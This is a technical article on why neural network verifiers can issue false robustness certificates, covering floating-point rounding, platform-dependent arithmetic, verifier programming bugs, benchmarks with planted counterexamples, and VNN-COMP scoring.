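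A verifier that accounts for rounding may certify fewer inputs or run more slowly, depending on the number format and the processor. GPUPoly rounds outward on graphics processors. In Murray's tests, it lost no certificates on any of five networks when it accounted for float64 rounding. Its float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the networks, and on MNIST it certified 90.46% of test images, down from 97.09%. Ordinary processors can round in either direction, but switching direction takes time. PyRAT's sound mode solved only one of Tsao and Talbot's nine problems before the time limit.

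Among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, only PyRAT comes with a claim of floating-point soundness, and that claim is limited to CPUs. On GPUs, PyRAT relies on PyTorch, which does not let a program choose the rounding direction. The organisers ran PyRAT on a machine with a GPU, as its developers had chosen, so the claim does not cover the competition verdicts that relied on the GPU. A buyer who receives a PyRAT certificate therefore needs to know which processor and settings the vendor used.

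Outward rounding is harder to add to a commercial solver because the verifier's developers cannot change the solver's code. In 2004, Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published a way to obtain a safe bound from a solver's approximate answer. A linear-programming solver proves a bound by multiplying each constraint by a number and adding the results. These multipliers are the dual solution.

On the earlier tiny network, the margin is m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, and the constraints are h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Multipliers of 1 and 1 make everything except a constant cancel, leaving m ≥ 0.5. Suppose the solver stops slightly early and returns 0.9999 and 1. The sum is then

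m ≥ 0.50005 + 0.00005z − 0.0001h₁.

If the solver treats the two small terms as zero, it reports a minimum of 0.50005, which is above the true minimum of 0.5. Neumaier and Shcherbina's method substitutes the worst values the variables can take, here z = −1 and h₁ = 1, and gets a lower bound of 0.4999. A bound computed this way is valid for any non-negative multipliers, even inaccurate ones, as long as the verifier rounds outward in this last step.

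The extra calculation is short, but it needs a finite range for every variable. Large ranges also weaken the result. For example, a leftover term of 10⁻⁶ on a variable that can reach 10⁷ may lower the bound by 10. The verifier then returns "unknown" where it might otherwise have returned a false unsat. In mixed-integer programming, the verifier would need a safe bound for every case in the search and would also have to check any extra constraints the solver derived.

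Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, but these can become very long because the product of two fractions may have as many digits as both together. Their certifier needed tens of hours to compute how strongly the layers of one CIFAR-10 network can stretch their input. Murray computed almost identical limits in 19.5 seconds by using float64 and tracking the rounding error. Exact fractions are more practical for checking a finished proof, which takes much less arithmetic than finding one.

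The easiest remedy is higher precision. Moving from float32 to float64 makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller, but verification is usually slower and uses more memory. It doesn't guarantee soundness, since larger weights can make the errors matter again. Zombori and colleagues add that a verifier more precise than the network could miss rounding errors that the network's designer deliberately introduced.

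A verifier can also represent every rounding step of the running network exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports how eight general-purpose program verifiers handled 912 verification problems of this kind. ESBMC solved 162 without a mistake and ran out of time or memory on the rest. PeSCo solved 49 correctly but reported 10 false properties as proved. Exact modelling therefore takes a lot of time and memory, and the tools that do it can have errors of their own.

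### When the errors are too small to matter

A vendor could reply that accidental rounding errors are tiny and can change a verdict only when the true minimum margin is almost zero. There is good evidence for this on ordinary networks. When Zombori and colleagues changed every weight of the original MNIST classifier by up to one part in a million, a much larger change than float64 rounding causes, MIPVerify's verdict stayed the same on every test image.

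Rounding in the running network caused the false certificates that Murray found on ordinary float32 networks. These certificates had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, while people normally certify these networks at radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

The reply is weaker if the vendor quotes the largest radius the verifier would certify for each image. With a precise verifier, that radius reaches almost exactly to the decision boundary, where rounding decides the result. Jin and colleagues found that for random linear classifiers the computed radius was too large about half the time. Fixing the radius in advance avoids this problem for most images. Low precision also weakens the reply. With float16, the radii in Murray's search rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

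The reply fails when someone has chosen the weights to make rounding errors large. Murray altered two further networks in this way, and each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. At the usual radii, the search refuted 204 certificates for the network that classifies pictures of clothing and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network. A buyer who checks for suspiciously large weights can still miss such changes. Zombori and colleagues also built versions of their small networks without such weights, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer on nearly all of them.

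## The verified model and the network that runs

A verifier that never made a rounding error could still certify a network that fails in use, because the running network rounds too. Two short sums, which Szász and colleagues use as examples, show how. One depends on precision:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value is 1. A chip that adds from left to right in float32 gets 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In float64, the same chip gets 1. The other sum depends on order:

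2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³.

Even float64 cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0. If the chip does the subtraction first, it gets 1.

If such a sum determines the margin, a property correctly proved for the real-number model can be false for the deployed network, as with the artificial networks described earlier.

### Where precision and order vary

Ordinary networks do not contain numbers like 2⁵³, but their results still differ slightly between machines. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added 10,000 copies of 0.01² on two Nvidia graphics processors, which should give 1. The A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.99999905, because the software uses a different multiplication routine for each chip and the routines group the numbers differently.

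The order can also change on a single chip. Image classifiers rely on convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture, and software libraries offer several algorithms for them. One, the Winograd algorithm, is faster but rounds less accurately. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) summarises earlier measurements in which the choice of convolution algorithm or processor instruction changed a network's outputs, sometimes within one platform. Batch size, the number of inputs processed together, had a similar effect on language models. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) lists further causes, including arithmetic units that use fast approximations, registers of different sizes, and software that simplifies the calculation before running it.

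With parallel execution, the same computation may give different results even on a single machine. In tests for *Mind the Gap* (2025), one PyTorch operation produced three different outputs over 10,000 runs with the same input on AMD hardware. Its outputs were consistent on Nvidia hardware.

Developers usually change precision on purpose. They may train a network in float32 and then compress it to 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers to save time and memory. This step, called quantisation, also changes the weights. If two classes have the weights 0.504 and 0.496, rounding to two decimals makes both 0.50, so the classes tie.

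Most of these differences never affect a label. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that a numerical difference is harmless when the margin is large and becomes visible only when it changes the leading class. But a robustness certificate covers every input within the radius, including the one with the smallest margin, and an attacker can search for that input.

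### A search on five implementations

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT carried out such a search in their 2021 conference paper *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained two small classifiers to resist attacks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of the MNIST test images at radius 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255. Jia and Rinard then ran both networks with five implementations of convolution, two on CPUs and three on GPUs.

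They dimmed each picture until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Next they used the verifier to find the point within the radius where the margin was lowest, and made tiny random changes around that point, looking for one that changed the running network's answer. They tried this on five implementations, with 32 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. With the Winograd implementation, it succeeded in 32 of 64 cases. Some searches failed because MIPVerify ran out of time.

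These counterexamples concern darkened pictures, and Jin and colleagues note that they do not refute the certificates of the original test images. The counterexamples also do not establish whether a false certificate comes from the verifier, the running network, or both, because MIPVerify rounds in its own calculations.

### Networks that depend on their environment

Szász and colleagues studied the behavior of the network as it runs separately from errors in the verifier. Their proofs concern a very simple network that adds fixed numbers. Interval arithmetic is sound if the chip adds the numbers in one known order and the verifier follows that order. If the chip may use several orders, a sound lower bound requires following the one that gives the lowest total.

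No simple rule finds the order of addition that gives the lowest total. When 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25 are added in float32, starting with the largest number gives 2²⁴ + 6, because each 1.25 rounds up to 2. Adding the small numbers first gives 3.75, and the total then rounds to 2²⁴ + 4. For some other numbers, starting with the largest gives the lower total. A closely related problem is NP-hard, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest total is also NP-hard in general.

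More precise verification methods have the same weakness. When the inputs are fixed numbers, the linear bounds of CROWN and the similar method DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic. DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, widens every interval to allow for rounding, but the allowance can be too small. In float64, adding 1 to 2⁵³ nine times, one at a time, still gives 2⁵³, and DeepZ's lower bound can be above this result.

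Szász and colleagues made five altered versions of an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers. Each contains a hidden component that does nothing in some environments and changes almost every label in others. Accuracy is 98.11% when the component is inactive and 0.11% when it is active. In one version, 32-bit arithmetic activates the component, and in another, 64-bit arithmetic does. In the remaining three, activation depends on the order of addition, and the versions differ in how many orders activate the component.

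The order-dependent versions ran in eight environments, combining two libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of processor (CPU and GPU), and batches of one or ten images. Batch size alone could determine whether a version worked. With PyTorch on a GPU, one version was wrong on nearly every image in batches of one but worked normally in batches of ten. With Flux on a CPU, the same version did the reverse.

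Eight verifiers then checked the first 100 test pictures at radius 0.1. Each certified between 94 and 97 of them on the original classifier. On the altered versions, a sound verifier should certify none. In the table, "found" means that the verifiers certified no pictures, and "missed" means that they certified about as many as on the original.

| What sets off the hidden behaviour | Environments where it appeared | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono |
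|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | missed | missed |
| Many orders of addition | 5 of 8 | found | found |
| Fewer orders | 1 of 8 | missed | found |
| Very few orders | 0 of 8 | missed | missed |

β-CROWN gave the same results in all three configurations that Szász and colleagues tried. DeepPoly and DeepZ failed two of the four tests even though their developers describe them as sound under floating-point arithmetic. Some of the successes were also accidental. MIPVerify and MN-BaB found one hidden behaviour because their own order of addition happened to set it off.

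One objection to the last row is that the behaviour every verifier missed never appeared in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues answer that listing every order a complicated system might use is very hard, so a verifier should cover them all. That difficulty matters less to a buyer who will run one fixed version of the software on one type of chip. The precision failures still matter to that buyer, unless the vendor verified the network in the precision the chip uses.

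Even a verifier that computed with exact fractions would certify the version that misbehaves in 32-bit arithmetic and the two versions in the last rows of the table, because the real-number models of all three behave harmlessly.

The altered networks contain very large weights, which Szász and colleagues admit makes them easy to detect. They designed the networks to demonstrate a point about verifiers and expect that an attacker could disguise them better. Möller and colleagues have since shown that an attacker can make common image classifiers label a chosen picture differently on different Nvidia chips.

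### Comparing the margin with the rounding error

A certificate carries over to the deployed network if the certified margin is larger than anything rounding could take away. In float32, rounding changes the result of one operation by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a chip adds up n products, a standard result limits the total error to

γₙ · S, where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

and S is the sum of the products' absolute values. (A further term for extremely small numbers is negligible here.) The limit holds whatever order the chip uses.

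Suppose a classifier with two classes and no hidden layers computes each score by adding 1,000 products, whose absolute values sum to at most 25 for every picture within the radius. Then γ₁₀₀₀ is about 0.00006, so each score is off by at most 0.0015 and the margin by at most 0.003. If a sound verifier has proved that the margin in real arithmetic is at least 0.01, the margin computed on the chip is at least 0.007 and the label cannot change. If the proved margin is only 0.002, the rounding error could exceed it, so the certificate might be false on the chip.

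An ordinary unsat verdict does not settle this, because it shows only that the margin stays above zero. The vendor would have to use the verifier to check a stricter condition, whether the margin stays above 0.003.

The allowance depends heavily on the number format. For the same classifier, it shrinks from 0.003 to about 6 × 10⁻¹² in float64. In float16, with u = 2⁻¹¹, it grows to about 31, which is far too large to be useful.

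Errors in the hidden layers also affect the margin. Suppose the last hidden layer's outputs have a combined error of at most 0.0001, measured as a straight-line distance, and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 20. These errors can then change the margin by up to about 0.002. This brings the total error to 0.005, which is still less than the certified margin of 0.01.

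Murray turns this reasoning into a certification method for networks of many layers. Let Dₖ be a limit on the error after layer k. The method computes

Dₖ = αₖDₖ₋₁ + βₖ,

where αₖ limits how much the layer can magnify an error it receives and βₖ limits the new rounding error. D₀ is zero because the input is already in the network's number format.

The method also uses a Lipschitz constant L for the real-number margin. It certifies the input x* at radius ε if, for every rival class,

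m̂(x*) − Lε − E₀ − E > 0.

Here m̂(x*) is the margin computed from the running network's scores, E₀ bounds its rounding error at x*, and E bounds the rounding error anywhere within the radius. The real-number margin at x* is at least m̂(x*) − E₀. Moving to another input within the radius lowers it by at most Lε. At the new input, the running network's margin is at most E below the real-number margin. If the margin is still positive after all three subtractions, the running network gives both inputs the same label.

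The running network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are. An analysis therefore can't take the simpler approach of working directly with such a constant.

Besides standard rounding, the guarantee requires that every neuron in a layer compute a plain weighted sum and that the activation function not round, as with ReLU. The method also checks that no input within the radius produces a number too large for the format. Because the error limit holds for every order of addition, the argument covers the variation that the verifiers failed to handle in Szász and colleagues' tests. However, the computer-checked version of Murray's proof assumes one order. The argument does not cover chip-specific routines that combine operations or accelerators that compute at reduced precision.

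Lipschitz-based certification also needs such a correction. These methods overestimate how sensitive a network is, but the false certificates that Murray found, described earlier, show that the overestimate is not always large enough to absorb rounding. The new method rejected all of them. On the networks with altered weights, it certified nothing at the usual radii, so it was safe there but of no practical use.

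On ordinary float32 networks, the correction in most cases only slightly reduces the number of inputs that can be certified. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten letters and digits.

| Network | Real-number model | With rounding allowance | With measured allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
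| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The last column comes from also running each network in float64 before deployment. Worst-case error bounds grow from layer to layer and can greatly exceed the real error. Measurements from the float64 run replace some of these bounds without weakening the guarantee.

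CIFAR-10 loses the most. Rounding error grows with the size of the numbers in the input, and a typical CIFAR-10 image, treated as a vector, is about 207 times as long as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture and loses only 1.16 percentage points.

The allowance for rounding lost no certificates in float64, but in float16 the method certified nothing. The method takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. Murray also compared it with GPUPoly, after adjusting GPUPoly to count less float32 rounding than it should. Even so, GPUPoly kept between 1.3% and 70% of the certified accuracy it had without rounding on four of five image networks, while Murray's method kept at least 76.6% on all five. Nobody has formally verified the Python program that carries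 out the checks, so a bug could still produce a false certificate.

### Verifying the program code

Another approach is to verify the program that will run. A network written in C has a definite number format and order of operations, and general-purpose software verifiers can reason about C programs at the level of individual bits.

Floating-point code can violate properties that hold in real arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but in float32 it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x = 15.000003. A verifier that works with real numbers cannot detect this decrease, but one that works with the C code can.

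Edoardo Manino and colleagues tested the limits of this approach in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains the 912 problems mentioned earlier, which range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each problem is a C program with a range of allowed inputs and an error statement that the program should never reach. For most problems, Manino and colleagues established in advance whether the program could reach that statement, by testing every possible 32-bit input, building the problem to have a known answer, or running a counterexample.

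Each of the eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, the verifiers solved 11% of the problems correctly and gave wrong answers on 3%. CBMC solved the most, 371, but it also reported 121 errors that did not exist. False alarms waste developers' time but do not certify an unsafe network. Only PeSCo made that more dangerous mistake, in the ten false proofs mentioned earlier.

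Size was the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but less than 10% in each of the four groups of purpose-built networks. On networks for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft, the average was 3%, and CBMC found all of the solutions. No verifier solved any problem about networks that estimate probability densities. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems in one group, and ten of the 16 involved layers only four neurons wide.

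These tools have not improved steadily with each version. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 problems, up from 162 the year before, but gave ten wrong answers. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114 problems. For now, a vendor could use these tools to check individual components of a network, but hardly a whole image classifier.

A proof about C code applies to the compiled program only if the program keeps the order of operations that the verifier assumed. The C standard also does not specify the exact results of functions such as the exponential, so different mathematical libraries can give different outputs.

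### Networks that compute with whole numbers

Fixed-point arithmetic removes the problem of addition order by storing each value as a whole number of small steps, such as 64ths. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. Rounding still occurs, for example after a multiplication, but at known places and by a known rule. One description of the calculation is therefore correct for every chip that follows the rule.

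Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get the same benefit from floating-point hardware. Every input to a layer would be a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, so each product and the exact sum would be multiples of s₀s₁. If the hardware's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact sum. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/64, for example, the error must stay below about 0.00012.

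Verifying such networks requires different techniques. The usual methods rely on ReLU consisting of two straight lines, but in fixed-point arithmetic it becomes a staircase with a very large number of flat steps. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), this makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient.

Researchers can verify a quantized network by describing it bit by bit and passing the description to a logic solver. Mirco Giacobbe, Thomas Henzinger and Mathias Lechner developed one such method for networks that use several bits per value. They reordered the sums inside the network, which made the problems easier for the solver and let them verify small networks. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) starts from a trained floating-point network, converts its C code to fixed-point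 arithmetic and checks the converted code. Developers usually prepare networks for small devices in the same way.

In theory, bit-exact verification is no harder in the worst case than real-number verification. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that the problem remains in NP when the property consists of linear inequalities, as local robustness does when the allowed inputs form a box. Properties about individual bits can be harder. The result means that precision alone is not a fundamental barrier to building faster bit-exact tools, though it does not speed up existing ones.

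Many 8-bit networks still use some floating-point arithmetic, because commercial compilers often keep floating-point scale factors between layers. Compilers also rearrange the calculation in ways that may not be documented, so a vendor may have no exact description to verify. *ProCerDCL* (2026) offers a weaker check that treats the compiled network as a black box, compares it with a reference network on random samples, and certifies a radius with a stated probability. In tests on 8-bit networks compiled with Nvidia's TensorRT, it reached a conclusion on 199 of 200 inputs. The check runs the same compiled program that the buyer will use, but random samples can miss a rare input that an attacker would look for.

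## Programming errors and tests with known answers

More careful arithmetic does not protect a verifier from ordinary programming errors. Duong and colleagues point out that these errors are hard to find because the leading verifiers are large and use intricate optimisations.

### Where verifiers go wrong

A verifier needs a bounding rule for every operation in a network, and one wrong rule can produce a false proof. Average pooling, for example, slides a window across the values in fixed steps, called the stride, and takes the mean at each position. The library auto_LiRPA calculates bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and its average pooling code was correct only when the stride equalled the window's width, so the windows did not overlap. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *SoundnessBench* that the library returned wrong bounds for overlapping windows without warning.

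If average pooling with a window of three and a stride of one is applied to five values in a row, the middle value belongs to all three windows, so raising it by 0.3 raises each of the three averages by 0.1. A calculation that wrongly assumes a stride of three puts the value in only one window and counts a third of its effect. The resulting bounds can be too narrow, and the verifier can then certify a network that violates the property being checked.

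Developers can check bounding rules before they use them. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing these rules and a tool that looks for unsound ones. In a trial with deliberate errors, such as a minus in place of a plus or a lower limit in place of an upper one, the tool detected unsoundness in every operation, usually within a second for the simpler operations. The verifier's code can still differ from the checked rule.

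Errors also arise in how a verifier uses other programs. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every property in a set about vision transformers, networks that process an image as a collection of patches. These proofs were unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver, although no entrant had found a counterexample to any of the properties.

A verifier that misreads its input files may correctly prove the wrong statement. If it overlooks one of nine rival classes, for instance, it proves only that the labelled class scores higher than the other eight. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, had no well-defined syntax. According to Ladner and colleagues, each team therefore wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in what they accepted. The 2026 revision of the format addresses this problem.

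Branch and bound adds the risk that a subproblem drops off the verifier's list. The verifier may then resolve all the others and return unsat even though the missing one contains a counterexample.

Mistakes in reporting a counterexample do less harm, because running the network on it exposes them. Agate, a new verifier by David Shriver, submitted some invalid counterexamples to the 2026 competition because of a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for output.

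False proofs are harder to expose because a counterexample may exist even when no tool finds one. Troxell and colleagues point out that the competition's scoring treats a property as true if no tool finds a counterexample, so a verifier that wrongly proves it gets full points. To catch this error, a tester needs problems whose answers are known independently of any verifier.

### Planted counterexamples

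Zhou and colleagues produce such problems by training networks to fail at points they choose. The points must be hard to find, because otherwise the quick search that most verifiers run first would find them and the proving code would not run.

The benchmark, SoundnessBench, has 26 small networks that each take 10 to 75 numbers as input, and it uses random data instead of images. For each network, Zhou and colleagues picked ten inputs and planted one counterexample near each, moving every coordinate up or down by at least 98% of the radius, so the counterexample lies close to a corner of the box. They also included ten inputs per network with no planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume the answer is always sat.

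Training then has two conflicting aims. One part trains the network to mislabel the planted point, but only until the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the point easier to find. The other part attacks the network in every round and corrects it wherever the attack succeeds. New corrections tended to undo earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the attack points from the last 300 rounds together. When they kept only the latest round's points in a test on one architecture, no planted counterexample stayed hidden.

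Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks much harder. One attack followed the slope of the margin for 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points, and another, AutoAttack, combined several strategies. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On two of the networks, these counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from an input with the correct label, compared with radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

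Four verifiers, some in more than one version or setting, then had 100 seconds for each problem. The table counts false proofs, with the number of hidden counterexamples in brackets. Tanh is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

| Verifier | Average pooling (20) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) | All others (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input box | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
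| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input box | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |

The pooling bug was found this way, and the test cases helped the library's developers fix it. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its connection to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine but have not found the exact cause.

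The absence of false proofs in PyRAT's row is weaker evidence of soundness than it looks. On the pooling and tanh networks, PyRAT also proved none of the problems without planted counterexamples, and a tool that runs out of time cannot give a false proof even if its code has bugs.

SoundnessBench can also miss large errors. Zhou and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT randomly drop a share of the new subproblems in each round of splitting. On the four networks they tried, neither tool gave a false proof until the share reached 38%, probably because the tools ran out of time before reaching a verdict. Splitting doubles the number of open subproblems, so a tool that drops a third of them can still end each round with more than it started with. In a second experiment, the researchers narrowed the tools' bounds on the inputs and neurons. The first false proof appeared only when the bounds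 had shrunk by between 26% and 50%.

The team behind α,β-CROWN competes in the annual competition and also proposes SoundnessBench for it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* disclosed in its description of the benchmark that every answer was sat. A developer who knows this can avoid all penalties by never answering unsat. The 2026 version has 60 problems on two networks, and only some of the problems contain planted counterexamples.

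### Logic formulas as networks

Each of the 100 networks in Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark encodes a logical formula with true-or-false variables. Manino knew beforehand that 50 of the formulas have a solution and 50 do not, so the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false counterexamples.

The encoding is easiest to see on a formula with two variables, p and q, and four conditions:

(p or q), (not p or q), (p or not q), (not p or not q).

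Each of the four possible assignments breaks one condition, so the formula has no solution. In the network version, p and q are inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 means "true", and "not p" becomes 1 − p. Each condition has one neuron, which computes ReLU(1 − the sum of the condition's two terms). For the first condition this is ReLU(1 − p − q), which is 1 if both variables are false and 0 if at least one is true. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the four neurons' outputs. At whole-number inputs, y₁ equals 1 exactly when all the conditions hold.

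Fractions would spoil this. At p = q = 0.5, the two terms of every condition add up to 1, so all four neurons give 0 and y₁ is 1 although the formula has no solution. A second output closes the gap. For each variable, two neurons can compute

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, adds these values up. The verifier has to determine whether any input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and the answer is sat exactly when the formula has a solution.

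The real formulas have up to 100 variables and three terms per condition. A formula with v variables and c conditions needs c + 2v hidden neurons. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* uses 96 networks of the same type to test general-purpose program verifiers.

In a network built this way, y₁ never exceeds 1 and y₂ never falls below 0, so a genuine solution meets both requirements with no margin. A tiny rounding error in a bound may rule the solution out, which makes rounding a plausible cause of the wrong verdicts that Tsao and Talbot obtained on some of these networks. The networks have only one hidden layer and no pooling, so SAT ReLU could not have revealed the fault in auto_LiRPA.

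### Networks that are robust by construction

Troxell and colleagues start from the opposite answer and build networks that are certain to be robust. One of their designs places a small front end before an arbitrary network. For an input x that ranges from a to b, the front end computes

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b).

Both ReLU terms are zero throughout the range, so the result is always t. With one such unit per input, the rest of the network receives the same values for every point in the box. That part of the network can be arbitrarily large and complicated, and evaluating it once still gives the margin for the whole box.

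With these and other designs, Troxell and colleagues found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers. Tests on a robust network can reveal an invalid counterexample, a crash or a weak method, but not a false proof, because "unsat" is the correct answer.

Testers can also derive new problems from old ones. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* describes ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The following identity, which holds for any t, shows how such a rewrite is possible:

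z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t.

Two neurons that switch on and off within the box can replace one that always passes z on unchanged, without changing the true answer. A verifier that returns sat for one version of the network and unsat for the other must therefore be wrong about one of them, even if the correct answer is unknown.

### Comparing tools and checking their bounds

Comparing different verifiers on the same problem takes less work, because it works with ordinary networks. In *DelBugV*, Elsaleh and Katz (2023) settle each disagreement by running the counterexample through the network, as the competition does.

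Comparing verifiers' results does not reveal an error when the tools share the faulty code, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did when both gave false proofs for the same ten pooling problems. The comparison is impossible when only one tool can handle the network.

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, checks a verifier's bounds by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the resulting neuron values with those bounds. The check needs neither a second tool nor a known answer. A value outside its bounds proves that the bounding code has a fault, even if the final verdict is correct. For example, the code is wrong if it bounds a neuron between 0 and 0.8 and some input in the input box gives 0.9.

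A buyer could apply this check to the exact network a vendor delivers. The samples may still miss a limit that is only slightly too narrow, especially if the neuron reaches its extreme value in a small corner of the box. The check also doesn't reveal a lost subproblem, which has no limits to compare.

Once a test exposes an error in a verifier, developers have to find the cause, which is difficult when the network has thousands of neurons. Elsaleh and Katz's tool DelBugV reduces the network to a smaller one that still triggers the error. Within a layer, it replaces the ReLU neurons that are active on the counterexample with copies of their input and the others with zero, then merges the layer with the next. It can also merge pairs of neurons. After each change, it reruns the faulty verifier and the second verifier it is compared with, and keeps the smaller network only if the two still disagree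 or the faulty one still gives an invalid counterexample.

Elsaleh and Katz applied this method to 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, involving Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. The networks shrank by 96.8% on average, and one went from 9,326 neurons to 12. In six of the 13 cases no hidden layer remained, so the tools disagreed about a linear function. Errors that remain after such a reduction can hardly come from the treatment of ReLU or from case splitting, and are more likely to come from rounding, file reading or the reporting of results.

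### How far a clean record goes

Suppose a tester draws n problems at random from a large collection in which every problem has a known counterexample, and the verifier gives no false proof. If it would give one on a fraction p of the collection, the probability of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

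The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 60 trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is therefore about 5%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

For the CIFAR-10 classifier described at the beginning, α,β-CROWN certified 6,604 of the correctly labelled pictures and left 1,750 uncertified. If the limits applied to that classifier, about 90 of the certificates could be false after 60 trials with no errors, and about two after 3,000 such trials.

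The calculation assumes independent trials, but bugs tend to affect whole groups of problems. When α,β-CROWN split on neurons, it gave false proofs for all nine problems with hidden counterexamples on one pooling network in SoundnessBench, and for none of the ten on another. Ten problems on one network may therefore tell us little more than one. PyRAT passed 186 problems, which would give a limit of 1.6% if they were independent, but they came from only 23 networks. Counting each network as one trial raises the limit to about 13%.

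Results from random trials also apply only to the collection of problems the trials were drawn from. SoundnessBench has 137 hidden counterexamples in fully connected networks and in convolutional networks with ReLU and no pooling. α,β-CROWN gave no false proof on any of them. A tester who had used only these problems would have calculated an upper limit of about 2.2% on the error rate, but the tool's error rate on the pooling problems was 50%. A vendor's network may contain an operation, a size or a range of weights that no test covered. Buyers can narrow this gap by planting counterexamples in networks with the vendor's architecture, but the results would still be about the verifier in general, whereas a checkable proof supports the individual verdict.

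Random trials of a verifier, however many, do not protect against a vendor who chooses the cases. If a verifier wrongly certifies 0.1% of non-robust networks, a vendor who tries 3,000 such networks at random has a 95% chance of getting at least one false certificate. A vendor who knows about a bug needs only one attempt. Before auto_LiRPA was repaired, a vendor might have obtained a false certificate just by adding a pooling layer with overlapping windows.

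An honest vendor can end up in the same position by picking the network with the best verification results. On the SoundnessBench problems without planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting reported proofs for 75% of those with average pooling and at most 55% of those with any other architecture. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for 100% of the problems with vision transformers, 50% with tanh networks and at most 20% with any other architecture. In both cases, the verifier was broken on the architecture with the highest certified share.

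## What the annual verifier competition shows

Since 2020, researchers have compared neural network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Its public results show how often the leading tools contradict one another. In 2026, 13 tools took part. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers grouped the problems into 24 benchmarks on subjects such as aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and image recognition. They ran every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost.

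### How the organisers decide who is right

A correct answer, sat or unsat, earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Unknown results, crashes and timeouts score zero. The organisers raised the penalty after 2022.

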